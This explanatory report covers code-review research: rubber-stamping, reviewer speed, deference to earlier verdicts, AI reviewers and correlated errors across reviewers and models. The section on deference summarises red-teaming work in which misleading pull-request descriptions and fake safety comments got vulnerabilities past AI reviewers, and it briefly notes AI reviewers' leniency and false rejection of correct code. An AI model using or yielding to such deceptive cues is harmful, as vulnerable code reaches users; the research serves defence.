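A reviewer can also let a defect through by approving a change without examining it properly. A busy colleague might open the change to the shop's postage rule, glance at a few tidy lines and approve it. Programmers call this *rubber-stamping* and associate it with the comment "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". A rubber-stamped approval looks the same in the records as a careful review that found nothing wrong, so researchers have to infer rubber-stamping from indirect signs.

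### Signs of rubber-stamping in review records

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) used three signs of weak scrutiny. They classed a change as self-approved if only its author had approved it, as undiscussed if no other team member had commented, and as hasty if approval came faster than 200 lines per hour. For example, a 100-line change approved less than half an hour after submission would count as hasty.

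The records include when a reviewer approved a change but not when they started reading it. Someone who ignores a change for two days and then approves it in ten seconds therefore doesn't count as hasty. The test for discussion can wrongly flag a careful reviewer who has nothing to say.

Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, listed seven bad reviewing habits and measured how often six of them occurred in 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects. They left out the seventh, LGTM ("looks good to me") reviews, because many of the 32 experienced developers they surveyed doubted that anyone could detect them accurately. One developer pointed out that he sometimes finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it immediately, which the definition would count as a bad review.

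Changes that only the author reviewed are easier to count, and they made up 35% of the total, ranging from 4% at Qt to 60% at LibreOffice. Under Qt's guidelines, developers should not approve their own changes, while LibreOffice allows its core developers to do so.

Doğan and Tüzün also looked for *review buddies*, people who review at least half of another developer's changes. In the four projects that used the review tool Gerrit, 150 of the 492 developers with at least 50 contributions had a review buddy, compared with 3 of 59 in the four projects on GitHub. Friends may go easy on each other, and Qt's guidelines warn against approving a change as a convenience to a colleague. But the buddy may also be the person who knows that code best, which would make the review better, and the counts don't show how often each is the case.

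Reading the reviews gives a better idea of their quality, though only for small samples. Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues read 100 OpenStack reviews, along with the code, for *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*. They judged 14 to be shallow, for instance because the comments dealt only with style although the change was complex. They found low participation in 32, but that category includes slow responses as well as brief ones.

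### Whether lightly reviewed code has more defects

McIntosh and colleagues tested whether weak review predicts later defects in Qt and two other open-source systems, VTK (which draws 3D graphics) and ITK (which analyses images). For each component, meaning a directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They first looked at *coverage*, the share of a component's changes that had gone through review. Their counts give these shares of components with at least one defect:

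| Release | Every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. ITK showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because many of its components that weren't fully reviewed hardly changed and so had little chance to gain a defect. A regression that controlled for differences such as size and earlier defects linked higher review coverage to fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0.

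Coverage includes changes that were approved without scrutiny, so McIntosh and colleagues then looked for their three signs in fully reviewed components only. Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in both Qt releases and in ITK. Self-approval was linked to defect counts only in Qt 5.0.0, and haste only in Qt 5.1.0. By their estimate, a typical Qt 5.0.0 component would have five additional defects if at least 84% of its changes were approved only by their own authors. They rounded such estimates up to the next whole number, so "five" could mean just over four, and "at least one defect" means only that the estimate was above zero.

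*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data, added data from Google's Chrome browser, and found that these links largely disappeared. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and with the choice of other variables in the model. Models without the review measures fitted the data as well or better. The strongest predictors of post-release defects were earlier defects, the size of the component and its authorship.

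Krutauz and colleagues found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files go on to have more. A file with a long history of bugs might receive many small fixes that nobody discusses, in which case the bugs would explain the lack of discussion rather than result from it.

Rubber-stamping may still be harmful. Both studies compare whole directories and treat silence or speed as a sign of carelessness, so they could easily miss a real effect. But a team can't use these records to estimate how many defects it would avoid by requiring more discussion.

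### Reading speed and defects found

The best-known limits on reviewing speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to the MeetingPlace conferencing software for ten months. Smart Bear, which made the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 of the reviews and described the results in CM Crossroads. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change exceeded 200 lines, or when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear concluded that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

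These limits are less exact than they sound. Reviewers may read some code quickly because it is simple and has few defects. Longer changes also score lower for the same number of defects found. A reviewer who finds two defects scores 20 per thousand lines if the change is 100 lines long, but 2 if it is 1,000 lines long. It is still plausible that reviewers who hurry miss more defects.

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. Smart Bear thought that the authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading 300 of these reviews, it favoured the first explanation because reviewers often disputed the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the program. This evidence doesn't show how many defects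 remained in the code.

The second explanation has some support from the eye-tracking study of code labelled as AI-written. Khojah and colleagues found that participants who used the prompt typically read it first and then repeatedly compared the code with it. Some treated the prompt as the requirement, so they were checking whether the AI had followed it. A reviewer who works this way would approve the postage fault if the prompt said "more than €50".

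### Whether an earlier comment steers the next reviewer

Review tools usually show each reviewer what the others have written. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether this helps or distracts. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two short Java changes. Both changes contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that correctly identified one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers recorded who found the other two bugs.

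The comment on the first change was about a missing null check on a value passed into the code, a kind of bug reviewers seldom look for. The comment on the second was about a mishandled corner case.

| Bug still to find | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
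| Second change: same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The comment made reviewers about five times as likely to find a second missing null check. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from others. The reminder effect is well supported for the unusual bug, but the absence of distraction is less certain, because a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect such as the drop from 82% to 67%.

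This experiment tests the effect of useful information, not deference to a verdict, because nobody in it saw an earlier approval or a mistaken comment. The closest human evidence on verdicts is an observational analysis of tens of thousands of changes by Thongtanunam and Hassan, which Spadini and colleagues cite. It found that agreement with earlier reviewers' votes was associated with how defect-prone a change was, though other factors mattered more. Later reviewers may have copied the earlier votes or seen the same qualities in the code.

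### Why the usual signs fail for AI reviewers

Speed is weak evidence of how thoroughly a model examined the code, because a model can process a long change in seconds. Almost every AI review would look hasty by human standards. Cross-product reviews on GitHub typically took 1.2 minutes to appear, and a person reading 200 lines an hour would read only four lines in that time.

Comments are no more reliable as a sign of real scrutiny. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had to separate CodeRabbit's substantive comments from notices that it had reached a usage limit. Anyone who simply counted comments would count those notices as evidence of review.

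An agent's action log is more informative because it records which files the agent opened and whether it ran tests. But it can't show whether the agent understood those files, and agents often miss bugs in files they have opened. Planting defects and counting how many the reviewer approves is a more direct test.

### Workload and limits on comments

Tired or overloaded reviewers approve too easily. At Mozilla, reviewers with longer queues missed bugs more often. Doğan and Tüzün say one cause of LGTM ("looks good to me") reviews is that a reviewer is too busy but isn't allowed to refuse. Smart Bear advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes because their concentration declines.

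Models don't tire, but an instruction to report only what they are sure of can have an effect similar to fatigue. A reviewer with that instruction might notice the postage fault but leave it out because it is only fairly confident. If the team treats a review without comments as an approval, the fault goes through. Unlike fatigue, an instruction is easy to change, and a team can measure its effect by running the same reviews with and without it.

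### Social cost and training to please

A reviewer who objects to a colleague's code risks an argument. Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* that such conflict was relatively rare at Google but had negative consequences when it occurred. Reviewers may approve code to avoid even a small risk of conflict, but this study doesn't measure how often they do.

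Models have no working relationships to protect, but developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer praise. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training biases models' judgement. A model trained this way may still reject bad code, since the same training can reward it for finding faults when someone asks for a review.

Some evidence of AI leniency comes from scientific peer review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares reviewers' ratings of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the final decisions. Depending on paper quality, ratings matched the decision 69% to 81% of the time in reviews written with AI help and 75% to 87% of the time in other reviews. In one quality band, 91.6% of the mismatches in AI-aided reviews were recommendations to accept papers that the conference rejected.

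This is weak evidence about code review. If the conference rejected most papers in that band, most of any reviewer's mismatches would be in the direction that last figure shows. People also wrote these reviews with AI assistance, and a paper has no test suite to settle who was right.

### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people share a job, each may assume that another will do it. This *diffusion of responsibility* is a common explanation for careless group review, but the code review studies here offer little support for it. At Mozilla, reviewers missed more bugs when fewer people joined the discussion. One developer in Doğan and Tüzün's survey recommended assigning reviews to a group instead of a particular person, so that code authors would get different points of view.

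There is no particular reason to expect an AI reviewer to leave work for other reviewers unless its instructions mention them. But a similar gap can appear when a team divides the review among agents. If one agent is told to look for security flaws and another for crashes, neither has been told to check the postage rule. The remedy is to have one reviewer check whether the whole change does what it should.

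### Deference to an earlier verdict

Of the four causes, deference has the clearest counterpart in models. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models functions from PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable and safe code. They added cues such as who had written a function, or that an automated analysis had marked it "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". All eight models were susceptible to such cues. The cues mainly changed how willing the models were to report a flaw, and had less effect on how well they could tell vulnerable code from safe code.

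Suppose a model reviews 100 changes, of which 20 are defective, and flags 16 of the defective changes and 16 of the sound ones. When the model is told that an earlier check found every change safe, it flags only 12 of the defective changes and 6 of the sound ones. Developers may think the reviewer has improved because two thirds of its flags are now correct instead of half, but it misses 8 defective changes instead of 4.

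The effect can also run the other way. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* points out that describing the author as a long-time contributor might reduce flaw detection, while describing them as a newcomer might improve it. A warning that code is vulnerable could likewise help a cautious model find more flaws, but with more false alarms.

Attackers can exploit this tendency. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI review systems in production use by writing misleading pull request descriptions and refining them over repeated attempts. Crude descriptions sometimes backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. Another experiment, ALIBI, used code comments containing invented safety claims, including fake reports from analysis tools. Hiding the comments from the model was a better defense than telling it to distrust them.

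By contrast, Thornton, also cited in *Trusting the Tool*, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples. The difference may come from the models or from how hard the researchers worked on the deception. A fixed set of comments is easier for a model to resist than descriptions refined until they deceive it.

These experiments used labels, descriptions and comments rather than a full review by another AI model, but they give good reason to expect that an AI reviewer will be more lenient after seeing another reviewer's approval. A second review would then be least useful for changes that the first reviewer had wrongly approved. A specific bug report is different because the second reviewer can check it against the code. It might also help a model find similar bugs, as it did for the developers in Spadini's experiment.

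### How people treat AI-written changes and AI approvals

People seldom leave a visible review on AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, and 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People visibly took part in the other 16%.

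AI authorship may not be the reason. In repositories where both agents and people wrote pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. However, when the author was an agent, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% when the author was a person.

These figures could overstate or understate scrutiny. Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review, although the approver may have read every line. They also counted "lgtm" as human review, because they couldn't reliably separate such remarks from detailed criticism.

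Developers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes, and they were more likely to withhold approval while uncertain. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described deeper checks, such as running the code and inspecting its tests. Another 9% described using AI to review changes first or sort them, so that people could focus on design and risk.

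Survey answers and GitHub records needn't conflict, since careful checks on a developer's own machine don't appear in those records. But people may also describe what they think they should do rather than what they actually do. Before Anthropic introduced AI review, its engineers were only skimming many pull requests, which suggests that reviewers may not check code carefully when there is a lot of it, even if they intend to.

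None of these studies measures whether people approve a defective change more readily once an AI reviewer has approved it. An experiment could test this by showing developers the same planted defects with an AI approval, with no AI review, and with an AI comment about a different fault. Until someone runs it, companies can't assume that keeping a human approval step adds an independent check, because the person may approve whatever the model approves.

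### When rejecting sound code is the larger problem

On short programs with a full specification, current models reject correct code several times as often as they approve defective code, so excessive approval isn't always the main risk. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviewers systematically overcorrected when judging whether code met its requirements. Nobody knows which error is more common on real changes, because the benchmarks don't measure false rejection.

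Too many false rejections can lead to rubber-stamping. Developers who learn that most objections are wrong may start dismissing them unread. An AI author might keep requesting reviews until the code passes. Farrag sampled a second verdict for 167 rejected programs that the benchmark labelled correct, and 28 (17%) passed, although the code hadn't changed.

Reviewing a rejected change again can correct a mistaken rejection of sound code, but it also gives defective code another chance to be approved. If a model had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular defective change, and each verdict were independent, the change would have about a 40% chance of being approved at least once in ten reviews. The risk would be lower if the model tended to catch the same defect every time.

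## Why separate reviewers miss the same defects

If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects, usually more than 16% (40% of 40%) get past both. The figure would be 16% only if the defects the first reviewer missed were no harder to find than the rest. They are usually harder, so the second reviewer misses more than 40% of them, even when the two work separately and neither knows the other's verdict.

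### Two reviewers and two types of fault

The mathematics comes from research on running several versions of a program side by side. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that even independently written programs should tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood and Miller extended their model in 1989 to programs written by deliberately different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the model to finding faults in a single program.

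Suppose a program has two equally common types of fault. The first type is slips that anyone can see in the changed lines. The second is faults like the one in the postage rule, which look natural to a reader who doesn't have the rule in mind. Reviewer A misses the first type with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.7. Reviewer B misses the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1. Overall, each reviewer misses a fault with probability 0.4.

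| Probability that the fault escapes | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviews once | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A reviews twice | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| A and B each review once | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Two passes by A miss 25% of the faults, more than the 16% predicted by multiplying A's 40% miss rate by itself. The second pass misses 62.5% of the faults that escape the first, because seven in eight of them are of the second type. A and B together miss only 7%, less than half of what multiplying their miss rates would predict, because each is good at finding the faults the other tends to overlook.

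### The general rule

For each possible fault *i*, let *pᵢ* be the share of all faults that are fault *i*, and let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the probabilities that A and B miss it. The model assumes that, for any particular fault, neither review influences the other. Reviews in separate fresh sessions nearly meet this condition, but it fails if one reviewer has read the other's approval.

Both reviewers then miss fault *i* with probability *aᵢbᵢ*, and their joint miss rate is the average of this product over all faults:

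joint miss rate = Σ *pᵢaᵢbᵢ*

Let *ā* and *b̄* be the two reviewers' average miss rates. The *covariance* of *a* and *b* measures whether the faults that are hard for A are also hard for B:

covariance = Σ *pᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) = Σ *pᵢaᵢbᵢ* − *āb̄*

Rearranging this gives:

joint miss rate = *āb̄* + covariance

The joint miss rate therefore exceeds the product of the average miss rates exactly when the covariance is positive. In the example, the covariance of A and B is −0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.07, below the product of 0.16.

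When the same reviewer reviews twice, *bᵢ* equals *aᵢ* for every fault, and the covariance becomes:

Σ *pᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *ā*)²

Squares can't be negative, so this sum can't be negative, and it is zero only if the reviewer is equally likely to miss every fault. Real reviewers find some faults harder to spot than others, so multiplying the miss rates always makes a second pass by the same reviewer look better than it is. In the example, the sum is 0.09, the difference between 0.25 and 0.16.

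A second review finds no new faults if the reviewer always reaches the same result, because each *aᵢ* is then either 0 or 1 and squaring it changes nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes something close to this case. It argues that an author and a reviewer from one model family are "two samples from the same prior", so their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone. This is the worst possible outcome because two reviewers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. But sharing a family doesn't by itself produce that outcome, since even a second pass by the same reviewer, A, lowers the miss rate from 0.40 to 0.25.

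The model can also help in choosing a second reviewer. If two passes by A would miss as many faults as two passes by B, one pass by each would miss no more than that, and fewer if their profiles differ at all. This follows because (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² is never negative, so *aᵢbᵢ* is at most the average of *aᵢ*² and *bᵢ*².

That conclusion doesn't hold when one reviewer is much stronger. If A misses 10% of every type of fault and B misses 60%, two passes by A miss 1% of faults, while A and B together miss 6%. A team choosing a second reviewer therefore needs to consider how good it is as well as how much it differs from the first.

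### When the author shares the reviewer's weaknesses

So far we have treated both types of fault as equally common, but how common each is depends on the author. Littlewood and colleagues did not discuss authors who share a reviewer's weaknesses, but we can apply their model to this case by changing only the shares *pᵢ*.

Suppose the reviewers stay the same, but the author tends to overlook the same things as A, so that 80% of the faults are of the second type.

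| Share of faults missed | Types equally common | Second type 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A once | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| A twice | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| B once | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| B twice | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| A and B | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A now misses 58% of the faults and B misses 22%, although they perform equally well when both types of fault are equally common. One pass by B also finds more faults than two passes by A. The share missed by both A and B doesn't change, because together they miss each type equally often.

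When the same model writes and reviews code, the author and reviewer have the same gaps in knowledge, so the defects the model introduces may be the ones it is worst at finding. A benchmark of defects from many authors would then overestimate the model's recall on its own code.

The 80% figure is invented. The effect could be much weaker in practice, since the models Blain and Noiseux tested identified most of their own insecure programs as vulnerable.

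### The railway signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an earlier experiment on software for railway signals. The experimenters trained half of 88 computer science students to find faults by reading code, and the other half to find them by testing it. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from real signalling projects. The analysis used results from 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

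The students worked alone, so Littlewood and colleagues calculated how pairs would have done from the share of each group that missed each fault.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

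In Program 2, checkers and testers tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers, while another was missed by 28% of testers and 81% of checkers. The covariance between the two groups' miss rates across faults was negative, so a checker paired with a tester would have missed fewer faults than if their misses were independent.

In Program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, so a mixed pair would have done slightly worse than if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but still better than two checkers or two testers. A mixed pair can be worthwhile even if the reviewers' weaknesses aren't opposite, as long as they overlap less than those of two reviewers of the same kind. With only eight faults per program, however, the exact percentages mean little.

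The mix of faults can also change which reviewer is better. In these data, a quarter of the faults involved rules for describing a train's route over the track. Checkers missed 70% of these faults and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if route faults made up half of the total, a checker would miss 51.9% of all faults and a tester 41.9%, reversing the original ranking.

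By the same calculation, two testers would do slightly better than a mixed pair, missing 19.2% of the faults compared with 19.4%. But the calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find. Repeating it with the results for individual faults raises the testers' figure to about 23%, while the mixed pair's barely changes. The same error could affect tests of AI reviewers. If a team measures recall only by broad type of defect, it will underestimate how many defects a second pass by the same model would still miss.

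### Programmers who made the same mistakes separately

The best-known evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes is about writing code rather than reviewing it. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without communicating. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. Engineers hoped this would make software extremely reliable, because if the versions failed independently, a majority would rarely fail on the same input.

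Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They suspected it was wrong because people working independently often make the same mistakes, such as mishandling boundary conditions. The postage fault is one such mistake.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

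Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the program worked with limited precision. When testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two ways the points can be arranged. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities.

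Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the high share of common faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or programmers may make many individual slips but catch most of them in testing, which leaves mainly the misconceptions they share. The second explanation is particularly relevant to code review because programmers usually test their code before submitting it, so the faults that anyone would notice may already be gone when reviewers receive it.

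### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the programmers were students, that the program was small, and that Knight and Leveson had not followed a proper N-version process or tested the programs enough. They also cited their own later experiment, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

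In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those from the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with no professional experience. They also argued that the critics' process reduced diversity because its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

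Their most important answer, about the 82 faults, was that counting identical faults can't show whether the failures were independent, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not reported a test of independence. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later ran one on 20 programs from a similar development process and also rejected independence.

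Knight and Leveson were right that their programs did not fail independently, but redundancy still prevented most failures. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, groups of three would have failed on only about one if failures had been independent.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that every controlled experiment they knew of had found groups of program versions more reliable on average than single versions. But some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular group will do well, and the degree of dependence between its versions has to be measured.

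### Coding agents that made the same mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of agent system, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. These 48 programs then ran on a million inputs.

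Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different agents or programming languages did not prevent these shared failures. The programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in most of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

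Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so these programs wrongly reported that the points would not fit.

Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 27 of the 48 single programs (56%).

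Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, much closer to the figure for groups of three. Voting protected well against a mistake that only one program made, but it could not remove the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs shared it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

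This experiment covers only one small program, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then formed groups of three or five from the rest.

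For each group, they measured the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain it would bring if the programs failed independently. Suppose single programs solve 88% of problems, and voting would raise this to 93% if failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 90%, the group has gained 2 of the 5 possible percentage points, or 0.4.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Groups of three | Groups of five |
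|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All programs from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Programs from at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped much more than varying the language or the prompt. Prompting for an unconventional solution did little to make failures more independent. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three. But even the most reliable pair solved 97% of problems, fewer than the 98% GPT-OSS solved alone. A team that already has one much stronger model may lose accuracy by letting weaker ones outvote it.

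Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. On extreme inputs, about 72% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, compared with about 66% on ordinary inputs. This qualifies the earlier finding that models are good at finding faults triggered by unusual inputs. Models may find more of these faults than people do and still tend to miss the same ones as each other.

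Programs can fail on different inputs because of the same mistake. For one problem about the arrangement of values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of the layout. Test results alone would have overstated how much the programs differed.

The models in this study were mostly small or old, and stronger models had more distinctive failures, so current models may do better. Both experiments also concern faults that models made as authors, and a model might notice a fault when reviewing that it would have made when writing. Experiments that compare AI reviewers by type of error, such as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), provide more direct evidence.

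### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

A single number can express how much a group's shared errors reduce its value. Suppose *k* reviewers judge the same items, and let φ be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that their errors coincide no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The effective number of reviewers is:

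effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

If each reviewer's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*, and the average of *k* correlated errors has variance (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Setting these two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula for the effective number of reviewers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that interpreting this number as a count of independent reviewers is exact only when all the reviewers' errors have the same variance.

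In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reviewed pairs of sentences rather than code, and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

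The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would raise that number toward a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Part of this correlation may come from ambiguity in the task, since people often disagree about such sentences. Models that interpret a word more strictly than most people do would all be marked wrong together. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. A second task had fixed correct answers and asked the models to choose the better of two responses, and there the nine models were worth 1.99 independent judges.

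Studies disagree on how much more correlated errors are between models from the same family than between models from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only slight, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which are from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference when models labelled products for online shops, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel outperformed each individual judge. Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review, so a team can't use either result to work out how many independent reviewers its own panel is equivalent to.

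In the worked example, two passes by reviewer A have a joint miss rate of 0.25, whereas independence predicts 0.16. Dividing the difference by the variance of A's errors, 0.4 × 0.6, gives a correlation of 0.375, which is close to the average in Kohli's panel. By the formula, two passes by A are therefore equivalent to 1.45 independent reviewers. A and B have a correlation of −0.375, so one pass by each is equivalent to 3.2.

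The effective number applies to averaging or voting, where a majority has to be right. In code review, one reviewer who reports a defect may be enough, and in that case extra passes help more than the effective number implies. By the formula, five passes by A are equivalent to only two independent reviewers, who would miss 16% of the faults. The five passes together miss 8.4%. That is still about eight times the 1% that five independent reviewers would miss, and nearly all the remaining faults are of the type that A finds hard.

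## Whether a reviewer from another model family finds more

A second reviewer helps most when it finds the defects the first one misses. A model from another developer is an obvious candidate because it is trained separately, but the two models may still make the same mistakes, since both may learn from much the same public code and text.

Several studies have measured how often models from different families make the same errors, mostly when answering exam questions or judging other models' answers. Few studies have compared code review by the model that wrote the code with review by a different model, and two that used the same pair of models seem to contradict each other.

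### Shared errors within and across families

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to thousands of questions. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

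Models agreed more when they shared a developer or a base architecture. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues' estimates for Helm imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 points more than two models of average accuracy. This is about six times the effect of sharing a developer. The same calculation for Hugging Face gives 5.0 points, slightly less than the effect of sharing a developer.

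Models from different companies can also make very similar mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. If two such models reviewed the same work, the second would add almost nothing to the first's review.

This measure is only indirectly relevant to code review, where what matters is how often two reviewers miss the same defect. The measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows whether they made the same mistake, but not how often both were wrong.

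Studies give mixed results on whether models from the same family err on the same items more often than models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images, reports an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. But in a fact-checking experiment, a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026)).

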